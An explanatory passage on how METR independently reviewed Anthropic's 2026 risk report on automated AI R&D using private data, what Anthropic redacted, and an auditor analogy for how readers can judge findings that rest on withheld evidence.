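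The first results show the value and limits of that access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the evaluators used a private version of the report and other unpublished data. They agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

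Readers of that assessment have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they cannot see. Even METR could not settle every question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A bank's auditor could use the same arrangement for guidance that contains health data or trade secrets. She would read the full records in private and publish her findings with a list of what she had to leave out. The customer still could not check the findings, but would know which ones relied on withheld records.
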